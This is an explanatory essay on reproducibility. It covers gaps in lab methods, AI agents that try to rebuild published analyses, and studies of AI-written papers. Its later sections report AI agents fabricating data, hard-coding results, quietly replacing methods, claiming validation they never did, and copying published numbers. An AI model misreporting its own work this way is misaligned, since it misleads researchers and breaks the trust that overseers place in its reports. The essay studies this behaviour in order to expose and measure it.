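Removing almost all of the systematic differences took more than a year of pilot experiments. Driscoll told the Buck Institute that unprecedented documentation had brought them "close to seeing identical results across the three labs", and hoped that journals would stop limiting the length of methods sections. But individual trials remained much less repeatable than the averages for each site, so even with a protocol this detailed, one failed trial would be poor evidence that a chemical doesn't work.

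### Does a replicator need the original laboratory's skill?

Mina Bissell, the cancer biologist whose laboratory was the west coast one in the breast tissue case, objected in *The risks of the replication drive* (2013) to plans for independent organisations to check biologists' results for a fee. She wrote that failing to replicate an experiment is sometimes much easier than replicating it, because many cell lines respond to the slightest change in their surroundings and a newcomer may introduce such a change without knowing. Members of her own laboratory could need months, or even a year, to repeat some of its experiments. She feared that hasty, failed replications would damage careful scientists and stop promising research.

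The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013), in *Replication backlash*, accepted that the cells might be this sensitive. But if the environment matters, he advised authors to "record as much of it as you can for the publication". He also argued that if a finding is so fragile that it takes a year to reproduce, readers should learn that from the article.

Both seem partly right. If an inexperienced laboratory quickly fails to reproduce a result, that may be only weak evidence against what the original scientists reported seeing. But if only one laboratory can get a result, the evidence supports a claim about what happens in that laboratory, not a broader claim about breast cancer. Anyone who hopes to develop a drug needs the effect to hold with different technicians and, eventually, different patients.

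### Saying which conditions matter

Authors can't list every condition, so they need a way to decide what to leave out. One proposal treats each omission as a claim that the omitted detail doesn't matter. Authors who leave out the stirring speed, for example, imply that any reasonable speed will work. Under this proposal, authors are responsible for judging correctly which conditions matter.

Authors can misjudge which details matter. The builders of the TEA laser ignored the transformer's inductance and stressed precise electrodes, but other laboratories showed that the inductance made a difference and that rough electrodes could work.

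In *Constraints on Generality*, the psychologists Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) recommended that authors end every paper by stating the people, materials, procedures and period to which they expect the finding to apply, and why. Authors who know of no other condition on which the result depends should say that too.

This fits Nosek and Errington's view that a study counts as a replication only if any outcome would be evidence about the original claim. When authors state the limits of their claim in advance, a team that stays within them runs a fair test, and the authors can't easily dismiss a failure by pointing to a new condition. If Otto Loewi had written such a statement about his frogs, he would not have listed the season. The failures with summer frogs would then have rightly counted against his claim as written, because it was too broad.

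Authors have a reason to resist, because a narrow claim looks less impressive than a general one. They may also guess wrong about which conditions matter. In Many Labs 5, experts' corrections to the protocols made little difference on average, so their beliefs about these conditions are best treated as predictions. The worm study shows how such a prediction can be tested. Six of its ten chemicals lengthened life in at least one strain, and because the researchers used 22 strains, they could see where an effect held and where it didn't, which they could not have learned from a single strain.

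### Have reporting rules helped?

Journals have mostly tried the simpler approach of giving authors a checklist. The ARRIVE guidelines for animal research appeared in 2010, after a survey of 271 studies found serious gaps. According to *Whole Animal Experiments Should Be More Like Human Randomized Controlled Trials*, only 13% of those studies reported assigning animals to groups at random, and 14% reported blinding the people who assessed the outcomes.

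Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested whether asking authors for a completed ARRIVE checklist improves compliance. They randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* to either this request or the usual process. No paper in either group complied fully. The only checklist item that clearly improved was the description of how the animals were housed and cared for, from 52% of papers to 74%.

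A more strictly enforced checklist did better. In 2013, the *Nature* journals began requiring one for papers in the life sciences. The NPQIP Collaborative Group (2019) checked whether animal studies from before and after the change reported randomisation, blinding, the calculation of sample size, and excluded animals. The share of papers that reported all four rose from zero to only about 16%, while similar papers in other journals stayed at around 1% or less. This was not a randomised trial, but the comparison with other journals makes a general improvement in reporting an unlikely explanation.

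Authors' statements that they followed reporting guidelines are not reliable. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 studies from 2018, of which 18 included a statement of compliance with the ARRIVE reporting guidelines. None came close to full compliance. Three papers included a completed checklist, and the answers didn't always match what was in the paper.

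The four items in the *Nature* evaluation also serve a different purpose from a protocol. They help a reader judge whether bias could have produced the result. An author could report all four without saying whether to stir or rock the tissue.

### Sixty experiments in Brazil

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which first reported its results in 2025, had several laboratories fill the same gaps in published methods separately. Its organisers chose 60 experiments from Brazilian papers. Each experiment used one of three common methods, with materials that anyone could buy. The organisers assigned each experiment to three laboratories and copied the published method into a protocol, leaving blanks where the paper gave no information. Each laboratory filled in the blanks without seeing the original results or getting help from the original authors. Reviewers checked each laboratory's protocol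 before the organisers registered it.

The laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 planned replications. This was a far higher share than in the cancer biology project, probably because the experiments were simpler. A committee that didn't know the results then rejected 53 of the replications, most often because the laboratory had departed from the protocol. Between 20% and 44% of the remaining experiments replicated, depending on the criterion.

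Better reporting in the original paper was at most weakly linked to replication success. Effects tended to shrink more when the paper described its methods poorly, but the correlation was only −0.23, and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.13). Results from the three laboratories often differed considerably from each other, but they differed somewhat more from the original. Gaps that each laboratory filled in its own way may have contributed to the differences between laboratories, but they can't so easily explain why 91% of the effects were smaller than in the original papers.

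The Brazilian organisers had reviewed every protocol, yet 95% of the replications departed from them. Many departures arose because cells or animals behaved unexpectedly, and the laboratories often said they couldn't have foreseen this without having worked with them before. The cancer biology team also departed from its protocols in two-thirds of the experiments it started. The Brazilian organisers suggest registering a protocol after the laboratory has run a pilot experiment and found out which steps don't work as written.

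The organisers had defined what counted as an independent repeat of a cell experiment, but many laboratories counted in other ways, and the committee rejected 12 replications for this reason alone. Laboratories also struggled to set benchmarks in advance. They often required a purity of genetic material that they couldn't reach, and so broke their own rules. So even the intermediate checks that offer a way out of the experimenter's regress are hard to write without experience.

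In other cases a laboratory had departed from its registered protocol for no particular reason. Many of the researchers seemed to regard a protocol as a general guide, and some preferred vague wording because it left them free to adjust. A reader could not have learned what these laboratories did from even a perfect protocol. The organisers could find out because they had given each laboratory a spreadsheet for recording how it carried out every step. Even so, six replications failed the committee's review solely because their documentation was insufficient.

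## How much do papers leave out when the whole experiment runs on a computer?

An experiment that runs entirely on a computer doesn't depend on cells, mice or unwritten laboratory skill. Its full procedure is already written down as code, because the computer couldn't have run it otherwise. So if a reader has the same data and still can't get the published result by following the paper, most likely the paper left something out or the reader made a mistake.

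Machine-learning researchers had this problem before AI agents could help with it. In 2019, Raff reported reproducing 162 of 255 machine-learning papers (64%) without using the authors' code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites that result alongside other studies that attributed similar failures to missing code, missing data and vague descriptions of experiments.

By 2026, researchers were handing this work to AI agents, which can attempt far more papers than a person can. A human team that gets stuck can email the authors for clarification, but the agents in most of these studies had to work out the missing detail or guess it, so in that respect they tested the written description more strictly.

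### Rebuilding 48 analyses from the text

Kohler and colleagues started with 48 economics and political science papers that other researchers had already classified as fully reproducible after running the original code on the original data. At least one procedure therefore produced each paper's published numbers, but the paper might not have described it well enough for someone to rebuild it.

The test had four steps:

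1. A language model read the paper and wrote out its methods without any results. The researchers also had a model copy the layout of each results table and blank out the numbers.
2. An agent received the methods, the blank tables and the original data, and wrote a Python program to fill in each table.
3. Software compared every number with the published one.
4. Where the numbers differed, another model compared the agent's code with the authors' code, looked for the step where they diverged, and traced the cause.

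The agents never saw the paper itself. In early trials, agents that could see the published results often copied them, so the researchers checked which files each agent had opened and whether it had typed in numbers instead of calculating them.

They tested four models in several scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and memory. Most of the comparisons concern regression coefficients, which estimate the size and direction of a relationship, such as how much an extra year of schooling adds to income. The strongest agent got the direction right for 91% of the coefficients it produced, and the weakest for 75%. Always guessing that a relationship was positive would have been right 68% of the time.

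More than 80% of the strongest agent's coefficients were close enough in size to fall within the original 95% confidence interval. This is a lenient standard here because a confidence interval allows for the luck of drawing a different sample, and the agents were using the same data. A perfect reimplementation would give the same number. The strongest agents matched the original number, after rounding, for somewhat more than 40% of the coefficients they produced.

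These figures also exclude coefficients that an agent never produced. The strongest agent produced 86% of the required coefficients, so it got the direction right for roughly 78% of the full set. The researchers also graded each number, giving an A if it was within 2% of the original and a B if it was within 20%, then averaged the grades for each paper. No agent averaged an A on more than about a fifth of the papers, or at least a B on more than 63%.

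The models might have seen some of these papers in training. To check, the researchers compared five papers published before the models' training cutoff with five published after it. They found no significant difference, but ten papers are too few to rule one out.

### Was the paper or the agent at fault?

Kohler and colleagues traced the largest share of the differences to the papers, which described the authors' code incompletely or contradicted it. The agents' own mistakes were the second largest source, and the strongest agents made fewer of them. Other differences arose because data were missing or because the first model lost a detail when it summarised the methods.

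These shares are rough because a language model assigned the causes. When people checked a sample, they agreed that 49 of 53 differences were meaningful, but they confirmed the stated cause for only 33 of 49 and were unsure about another 10. Using a different model as the judge also changed the share of errors attributed to agents. So there is good evidence that papers left out details that changed the results, but much weaker evidence of how often this happened.

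The three individual examples are easier to assess. One is the paper that didn't say whether 100 or 200 meant the Democrats. In another, the data recorded party support with codes such as A1 and A5. One agent took A1 and A2 to mean support for the Democrats, but the right codes were A4 and A5.

The third paper reported an F-statistic, a common kind of test statistic, without saying which version. It came from a command in the statistics program Stata that reports the Kleibergen–Paap version. One agent used the default from a Python library, and its table received a D. Another built the Kleibergen–Paap version by hand and received a B. In each of these cases, half a line in the paper would have supplied the missing detail.

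Authors can't anticipate every such question, though. The 48 papers came with an average of 5,599 lines of code each, and no methods section could describe all of it. Kohler and colleagues suggest treating the code as the authoritative record of what researchers did and using the paper to explain why. They conclude that agents can often recover published results from text and data, but imperfectly, and that poor documentation may be an important obstacle alongside the agents' own limits.

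### One description, twelve answers

If a paper leaves open one choice with three reasonable options and two choices with two each, its description fits 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 different procedures. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran all 12 for one astronomy paper.

That paper, by Rix and colleagues (2022), is about stars near the centre of the Milky Way that contain few heavy elements. It gives their spread around the centre as about 2.7 kiloparsecs (kpc; one kpc is about 3,260 light years). In Wang and colleagues' first attempts, every run confirmed the paper's main qualitative finding, that these stars cluster towards the centre. But the runs didn't give 2.7 kpc, and the paper's selection rule produced nearly 30,000 stars, while the published analysis used about 18,000 to 20,000.

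Wang and colleagues identified three choices that they thought the paper left open:

- which stars to include (three options)
- whether to leave out the part of the sky close to the plane of the Galaxy
- whether to correct the stars' parallaxes for a known error

A star's parallax is the slight shift in its apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun, and astronomers use it to calculate the star's distance. Parallaxes from the Gaia spacecraft have a small systematic error, which the Rix paper gives as 0.02 milliarcseconds. The error matters for stars near the centre of the Galaxy, whose parallaxes are only about 0.125 milliarcseconds, which corresponds to 8 kpc. Adding 0.02 to that parallax reduces the calculated distance by about 1.1 kpc.

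The team fixed all 12 combinations in advance and did not use the published value to choose between them. Every combination ran without trouble, and the answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kpc, with the largest 63% above the smallest. One combination gave about 2.70 kpc. Nothing in the other 11 runs would have warned someone who didn't know the published value that anything was wrong.

How many procedures the paper left open depends on the reader. The paper stated the parallax correction and cited the work behind it. The agents read the correction's value but didn't realise that it should affect the later calculation until they saw how much difference it made. An experienced astronomer might have applied the correction automatically, which would have left six procedures to choose from instead of 12.

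However, the true number could be much higher than 12. The study varied only three choices, and the mismatch in the number of stars suggests that the authors may have applied another selection rule that the paper doesn't mention. Ten independent yes-or-no choices would allow 1,024 procedures. Many of them might give nearly the same answer, so the count doesn't measure how much harm the gaps do. To measure that, someone has to run the alternatives and compare the answers.

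Wang and colleagues also examined 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*. Two models processed each paper, and a human expert reviewed every problem that the team kept. In 11 of the 13, a reader trying to get from the public data to the published number had to make at least one choice that the paper didn't settle. This test is strict because one open choice is enough to fail it, and the team did not measure how much each choice mattered. The sample is also small, and the team picked papers with public data and widely accepted conclusions.

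The study's own methods section has similar gaps. In a copy of the preprint from 28 September 2026, a note reading "to be completed at submission" replaced the model names and versions, the random seeds and the number of runs. Wang and colleagues wrote that a reproducibility package would contain these details, but a similar note replaced the package's address.

### Does releasing the code solve the problem?

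The agents in Kohler and colleagues' study had to work without the authors' code, although it existed. Salunkhe and colleagues instead gave agents whatever the authors had released. For each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, they decided in advance which published number an agent had to reproduce, how close it had to get, and how much computing it could use. For one paper, the number was an accuracy of 79.42% at classifying a standard set of satellite images.

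They sorted the papers by whether the authors had released their code and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Without the weights, an agent has to train the model again.

| What the authors released | Papers | Most papers reproduced by one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code but no weights | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| No code | 33 | 5 (15%) |

The team tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best on the first two groups, and Muse Spark 1.2 did best on the papers without code. The team left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models to limit costs, so stronger agents might well have reproduced more.

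The three groups fall in the order we would expect if missing code and weights make reproduction harder. But each group contained different papers, and authors who release everything may also write clearer methods sections or run simpler experiments. The gap between the first two groups is small enough that it could be due to chance. Some of the released code may also have been in the agents' training data, which would make code look more helpful than it is.

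Even with code, data and weights, the best agent failed on 20 of 34 papers. Failed attempts used 29% of their budget on average, so lack of computing power doesn't seem to be the reason. In 24 of the four agents' 136 attempts on the 34 papers, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a number too far from the published one. In another 18, the agent tested the wrong item from the authors' release.

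For seven papers in the benchmark, the authors had released a settings file or model description that gave a different setting from the paper. Some packages that the authors' code needed also had no ready-made version for the processors in the team's computers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved one such problem by rebuilding the package from its source code. MiniMax-M2.7 failed at this stage much more often.

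The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write a new version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method usually tested the rebuilt part against another figure in the paper before using much computing time. Authors can make this check easier by reporting intermediate results, as the cancer biology team set a benchmark for its cells before the main experiment.

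Access to the original code and data also helped agents in materials science. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on 85 claims from ten papers. When the agents had to reconstruct the procedure from the paper with only general-purpose tools, all but one had a success rate close to zero. When they also had the paper's specialised code, models or data, success rates ranged from 37% to 71%. In a third group of tasks, the agents received the simulations' final output and mainly had to judge whether it supported the claim. They succeeded on only 36% to 45% of these, so missing instructions were not their only difficulty.

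### What is missing from released code

Authors can release code that covers only part of what they did. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Authors had released code for 87 papers, but only 8 had code that the system could find for every result it traced. The system reported a median of seven discrepancies per paper, mostly incomplete code or code that did something different from what the paper described. Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 10% incorrect or trivial, so most of the discrepancies seem to be real.

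Users' complaints about released code show how such gaps appear in practice. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,553 problems that users had reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for 1,149 machine-learning papers. More than half were what the researchers call "silent wrong setup", where the code ran without crashing but something about the setup was wrong. The user may then get a plausible number and attribute it to the paper's method.

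These complaints can't show how common the problem is. Li and colleagues started with 12,686 accepted papers and kept only those with at least one complaint, and a few popular projects attracted many complaints. If nobody complained about a paper, its code may work, or nobody may have tried it.

They also asked agents to predict the complaints by reading the paper and the code, without running anything. With ten guesses per paper, the best agent identified 25% of the reported problems exactly, and 58% if closely related problems also counted. Authors could therefore probably find many of the gaps before publication by giving an agent the paper and the code, though it is less clear how many false alarms they would have to sort through. The study reports a false-positive rate of 3.5% for this agent, but that rate covers only problems the agent still reported after the authors had fixed them,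 not problems it made up.

Human teams have found that released code often starts too late in the analysis. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes reproductions of 64 articles that *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles when they started from the final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. Running the final analysis was often easier than reconstructing how the original researchers had cleaned the data, excluded participants and built their variables.

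These are many of the steps that Kohler and colleagues' agents had trouble with. Authors may find such steps too tedious to describe, and they often carry them out before the point where the published code begins.

### 2,226 papers in 19 days

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and alphaXiv, which hosts discussions of research papers, organised a much larger effort. They aimed to reproduce the major claims of every paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, according to the guide for agents in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*. From 15 July to 2 August, volunteers chose papers, had their own coding agents work on them, and published a logbook of each attempt. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) reports that an automated judge then checked the logbooks claim by claim.

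Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers, or 12%, were fully reproducible by its standard. In 23%, at least one claim was false or in dispute.

Many attempts on the remaining 88% of papers were inconclusive rather than failures, because the authors hadn't released something essential or because the participant had the resources to run only a small version of the experiment. A small version can wrongly support a claim or wrongly contradict it. For some claims, the counterexamples appeared only after a long run, so short experiments missed them.

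Some of the problems the organisers confirmed were mismatches between a paper and its code. In one case, the theory used one loss function (the quantity a model learns to minimise) and the code used another. Other problems had nothing to do with missing detail. One paper had a flawed theorem about robustness, and in another, meaningless filler tokens had distorted the evaluation. A perfect description of the method would have helped readers find these mistakes, but the claims would still have been wrong.

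Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and review found that some claims participants had reported as false were correct. The competition offered a prize for the best negative result, which gave participants a reason to look for errors but also to announce them too soon. Abid concludes that people still need to check agents' work for flawed assumptions and for results that look different over a longer run.

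### What a failed attempt shows

An agent's failure to reproduce a result doesn't show that the paper was incomplete. In Kohler and colleagues' comparison of coefficients, the strongest and weakest agents used the same model, GPT-5.4, in different scaffolds, and worked from the same descriptions of the same papers. The gap between them, 91% versus 75%, must therefore have come from how the agents worked.

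The same agent can also get different results from the same paper. Kohler and colleagues had two agents each attempt the analyses of 20 papers three times. The average grades were fairly stable, but two attempts at the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors in 25% to 32% of comparisons. Someone who ran the agent only once might blame the paper for a difference that would have disappeared on the next attempt.

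Salunkhe and colleagues had a similar problem with the 76 attempts that followed a paper's method faithfully but missed the published number. No human had reproduced the same papers on the same computers, so the team couldn't tell whether the misses came from agents' mistakes or from random seeds and different hardware. Huang and colleagues, who built their tasks with help from the original authors, warn against treating an agent's failure as direct evidence against a paper.

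To show that the paper was at fault, someone has to find the detail it omitted or left ambiguous and show that another reasonable reading gives a different result. Kohler and colleagues could do this by comparing the agents' code with the authors' code. Wang and colleagues did it by running the alternative readings. Without either kind of evidence, a low success rate could reflect bad papers, weak agents or both.

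### What a lucky guess hides

A successful attempt can also hide an omission, because an agent that guesses the missing detail correctly still reproduces the published number. The agent that correctly took 200 to mean the Democrats worked from the same incomplete description as the one that chose 100. If Kohler and colleagues had tested only the first agent, they might never have noticed the omission.

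If a paper omits a choice between two options, an agent that guesses at random will be right half the time, so a single attempt would miss half of these gaps. Three agents guessing independently would all be right only one time in eight. Otherwise, at least one would fail to reproduce the published number, which would give someone a reason to look for the gap. But copies of the same model may well make the same guess, so trying different models should reveal more gaps than rerunning one.

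As agents get better at working out details that papers leave out, they will probably hide more of the gaps. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) describe a paper as a lossy compression of the research behind it, meaning that a reader can't recover everything from the text. They trained an agent, Faraday, to recreate figures removed from published papers. They wanted it to learn, among other things, to work out missing details. According to their automated judge, Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and on 60% of the tasks from other sciences.

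Agents' ability to fill gaps in a paper is useful to anyone who wants the result, but it makes them less useful for detecting incomplete papers. If every competent agent fills a gap in the same way and for a good reason, the omission probably does little harm. But a high score doesn't show whether the agents knew the answer or were lucky.

An agent can match a published result without running the right experiment. In one of Huang and colleagues' cases, an agent reproduced the published figure almost exactly but had calculated it on the wrong subset of the data, so the match was little help in judging whether the paper's conclusion was correct.

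The choice of what to check can also make a successful replication look more complete than it is. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, had an agent turn a paper's claims into a list of targets and record evidence for each one. According to the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the agent matched all 158 targets in 12 runs on four papers. But repeated runs divided the papers into different targets and differed in how closely their numbers matched the originals, so a perfect score could mean different things in different runs.

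In their audit of the *Nature* papers, Wang and colleagues counted a paper as incomplete if the reader had to make a choice that the text didn't settle, even if the reader's first guess would have been right. This avoids the problem of lucky guesses because the audit didn't depend on matching the published number.

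## Do AI systems describe their own experiments accurately?

The main flaw in human authors' write-ups is that they omit details of their methods. An AI agent writing up its own experiment can do the same, but it may also describe a procedure it never ran. Unlike an omission, an invented procedure leaves no gap for a careful reader to notice, and it can make a paper look more thorough than an accurate one.

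*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro whose report did not match its work. The agent compared how two texts, by Dugdale and Estabrook, treated environment and heredity. It reported a robustness check in which it had catalogued 30 statements about environment in one text and 14 about heredity in the other. The code contained no such catalogue, only 21 features that the agent itself had scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. The agent also claimed to have coded both texts in full, although its downloads broke off partway through. An AI grader gave the report full marks without ever comparing it with the code.

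### Checking 6,978 claims against the code

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues measured how often this happens in 144 AI-written papers that came with code. They treated every number in a table or results section, and every figure label, as a separate claim, for a total of 6,978. A coding agent compared each claim with the paper's code and saved logs, and ran the relevant code if those weren't enough to decide.

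Half of the claims passed. The agent couldn't check another 28.8% because the code was missing or the evidence was insufficient. The remaining 21.2%, or 1,479 claims, contradicted the code, the data or the results.

Chen and colleagues call all these contradictions "fabrications", including those that came from programming bugs. The word suggests an intention to deceive, but their method doesn't test for one, so "mismatch" is a safer term.

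The papers came from five sources. Some came from the automated research systems AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS. The others were submitted to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author, though people could help with them.

| Source | Papers | Claims verified | Claims that could not be checked | Claims mismatched | Papers with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
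| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Among the claims the agent could check, 37% were mismatched in the accepted conference papers, compared with 14% in AI Scientist's papers. As a share of all claims, mismatches were slightly less common in the conference papers, but only because the agent had too little evidence to check most of their claims.

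The overall rate of 21.2% also depends heavily on which papers the team included. The rejected conference submissions account for about half of all the mismatches. The study included no human-written papers, so it can't show that AI authors are less accurate than people. Iversen and colleagues' audit of NeurIPS papers showed that the human rate is not zero.

FARS did far better than the other sources. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because it had more advanced models and a better division of labour between agents. Its developers also ask reviewers to check every paper against the code, logs and raw outputs, according to *FARS* (2026). Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most.

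Six AI researchers checked the tool's findings on 30 of the papers. They confirmed 142 of the 144 mismatches it had reported, a precision of 98.6%, though they agreed with its classification of only 84% of those. They didn't search for mismatches the tool had missed, because that would have taken too much work.

Claude Code, the checking agent in the full study, probably missed many mismatches. The team also tried Codex on the same 30 papers. Codex raised more false alarms, but the researchers confirmed 270 of its findings. Unless Codex divided the papers into many more claims, Claude Code must have overlooked more than a hundred real mismatches. The true mismatch rate for the 144 papers is therefore likely to be higher than 21.2%.

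### Hard-coded results and invented data

Of the 1,479 mismatches, 1,174 concerned the experimental procedure. In 44.6% of these, the code used hard-coded or simulated values in place of part of the experiment. Another 24.0% came from a wrongly implemented formula or metric, and 18.8% from steps that ran differently from the description.

One conference submission reported that its method succeeded 85.5% of the time. The paper defined success as reaching a task's goal within a set number of steps. The evaluation script produced the rate by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, not by counting successes, so a rerun would appear to confirm the result.

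Another 99 mismatches concerned the data, and in about two-thirds of them the system had invented data in place of the real data described in the paper. For example, one submission claimed a 15–30% improvement over earlier methods on real datasets, but the code contained no such comparison, only scores the system had typed in. A comment in the code read "For demonstration, creating synthetic data", yet the paper presented the result as real.

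### Implementation drift

Some substitutions begin as workarounds for technical problems. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts to have agents take a machine-learning idea to a finished paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the planning, and Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the code and ran the experiments.

The agents' first three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper on a method for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The paper reported that the method had serious limitations. It was among the 48 papers that Agents4Science accepted from 254 valid submissions, and it passed the organisers' audit of its code. A person noticed faulty output that the evaluation agent hadn't flagged, and people helped edit the paper to tone down its claims.

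Trehan and Chopra use "implementation drift" to describe agents moving from the specified method towards something simpler and more familiar when they ran into difficulty. One project was meant to test a form of tree search, in which a program looks ahead through possible sequences of actions. Training completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour, so Claude Code replaced the tree search with a standard actor-critic method, in which one part of the system chooses actions and another estimates how good they are.

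The project still called its method "Stochastic-DTS", where DTS stands for differentiable tree search. An evaluation agent noticed that the name was misleading and recommended documenting the change. A paper that followed the original plan would have described a method that nobody had tested.

Researchers also simplify experiments that turn out to be too slow, which is fine if they report it. The description becomes false when the author writes it from the plan instead of the final code. Trehan and Chopra's agents were prone to a similar error with results, because they judged the experiments from summary files written along the way instead of the raw logs. The agents repeatedly reported success when the experiment had clearly failed.

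Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, looked for unreported shortcuts in 30 runs in which agents tried to reproduce machine-learning experiments. Although 93% of the runs executed successfully, only 13 of the 30 were free of shortcuts. The other 17 often had more than one:

| Problem | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early but claimed full validation | 16 | Tested one of three required configurations |
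| Changed the procedure without reporting it | 6 | Trained a model from scratch after failing to download the pretrained one |
| Replaced the core method | 5 | Looked up exact matches when the text generator failed |
| Ran at too small a scale, which reversed the conclusion | 4 | Found that simple models beat the one the paper had proposed |
| Saved correct numbers under the wrong labels | 2 | Used non-standard names in the results file |

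The first three problems are more relevant here, because a reader would believe that the agent had done something it hadn't. The lookup matched the expected scores, so comparing numbers alone would not have exposed it. The last problem is a formatting error, and an agent could draw the wrong conclusion from a small-scale run even if it described the run accurately.

### When the correct number was already in the logs

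In the remaining 206 mismatches in Chen and colleagues' study, the reported number was wrong, rather than the procedure or data. In 85.9% of these (about 177 claims), the number conflicted with logs or other results the system had already saved. One FARS paper reported an improvement of about 10 percentage points, but its results file gave 2.2.

A checker can find an error like this by comparing the number in the paper with the saved results, without repeating the experiment, which might take days and might give a slightly different answer. The system that wrote the paper could have made the same comparison before publication. Without the saved results, the reader would have had to rerun the experiment or trust the number.

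Saved results don't reveal every kind of mismatch, however. If a script produces a hard-coded score, the log will contain that score and match the paper, so the reader has to check the code as well. Agents may also invent the data. *PRBench* (2026) describes agents that filled the output files with made-up values when a physics simulation failed.

An agent also needs to be given the results when it writes. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), an AI reviewer criticized papers for having too few ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to measure its contribution. The writing agent often responded by inventing some, and the paper's review score went up. The developers told the agent not to invent data or results, but it tended to continue until they also gave it enough real ones.

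Checks that an agent can't skip may work better than instructions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which an agent working from a prompt alone claimed eight successes on eight tasks, none of them verified. The gap between claimed and verified success closed only after the developers built verification into the system.

### What reviewers can see in the paper

AI reviewers missed most of the mismatches that Chen and colleagues found in the conference submissions. The reviews raised concerns about 142 of the 1,027 mismatches in 38 papers, or 13.8%. The AI reviewers did worst on mismatches in the experimental procedure, noticing 10.2% of them.

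Reviews that noticed a mismatch usually did so because the paper contradicted itself. Only 2 of these 49 reviews mentioned a difference between the paper and the code. Reviewers who rely on the text can't do much better, because they can't tell a consistent account of an imaginary experiment from an account of a real one.

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 papers that six automated systems wrote on topics taken from outstanding papers at a 2025 conference. AI reviewers accepted 10 of the 37 that were long enough to review. Three people then assessed each of those 10 and were more sceptical, reporting fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their assessments. That figure includes claims that merely lacked evidence, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers.

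The results for one system suggest that people can miss fabricated results too. CycleResearcher writes papers without running experiments, so any new experimental results in them are invented. Yet reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their assessments of its papers, the lowest rate of the four systems with an accepted paper.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), papers by all three coding agents scored lower when reviewers also saw the code and logs. Scores for Claude Code and Kimi Code fell about twice as far as those for Codex. Codex often presented its papers as pilot studies, which reduced the number of false claims but limited what the papers could show.

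### Do newer systems do better?

Many of these findings concern models that are now old. AI Scientist and most of the systems in MLReplicate used models such as GPT-4o, while Trehan and Chopra's agents, like MLR-Agent, used models from 2025. The best evidence on newer models comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

Nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. An author of each original paper proposed the direction for the follow-up and set the standard it had to meet. The agents also received a list of integrity requirements, for example that every reported number must be traceable to a log. GPT-6-Astra judged all 135 follow-ups, and a paper failed the integrity check if it broke any requirement.

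| Agent's model | Papers that passed, out of 15 | Average share of integrity requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% |

Of the 114 papers that failed, 90 didn't match their code, 85 had reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 had claims by the agent that it had completed work when it hadn't. Many papers had more than one of these problems.

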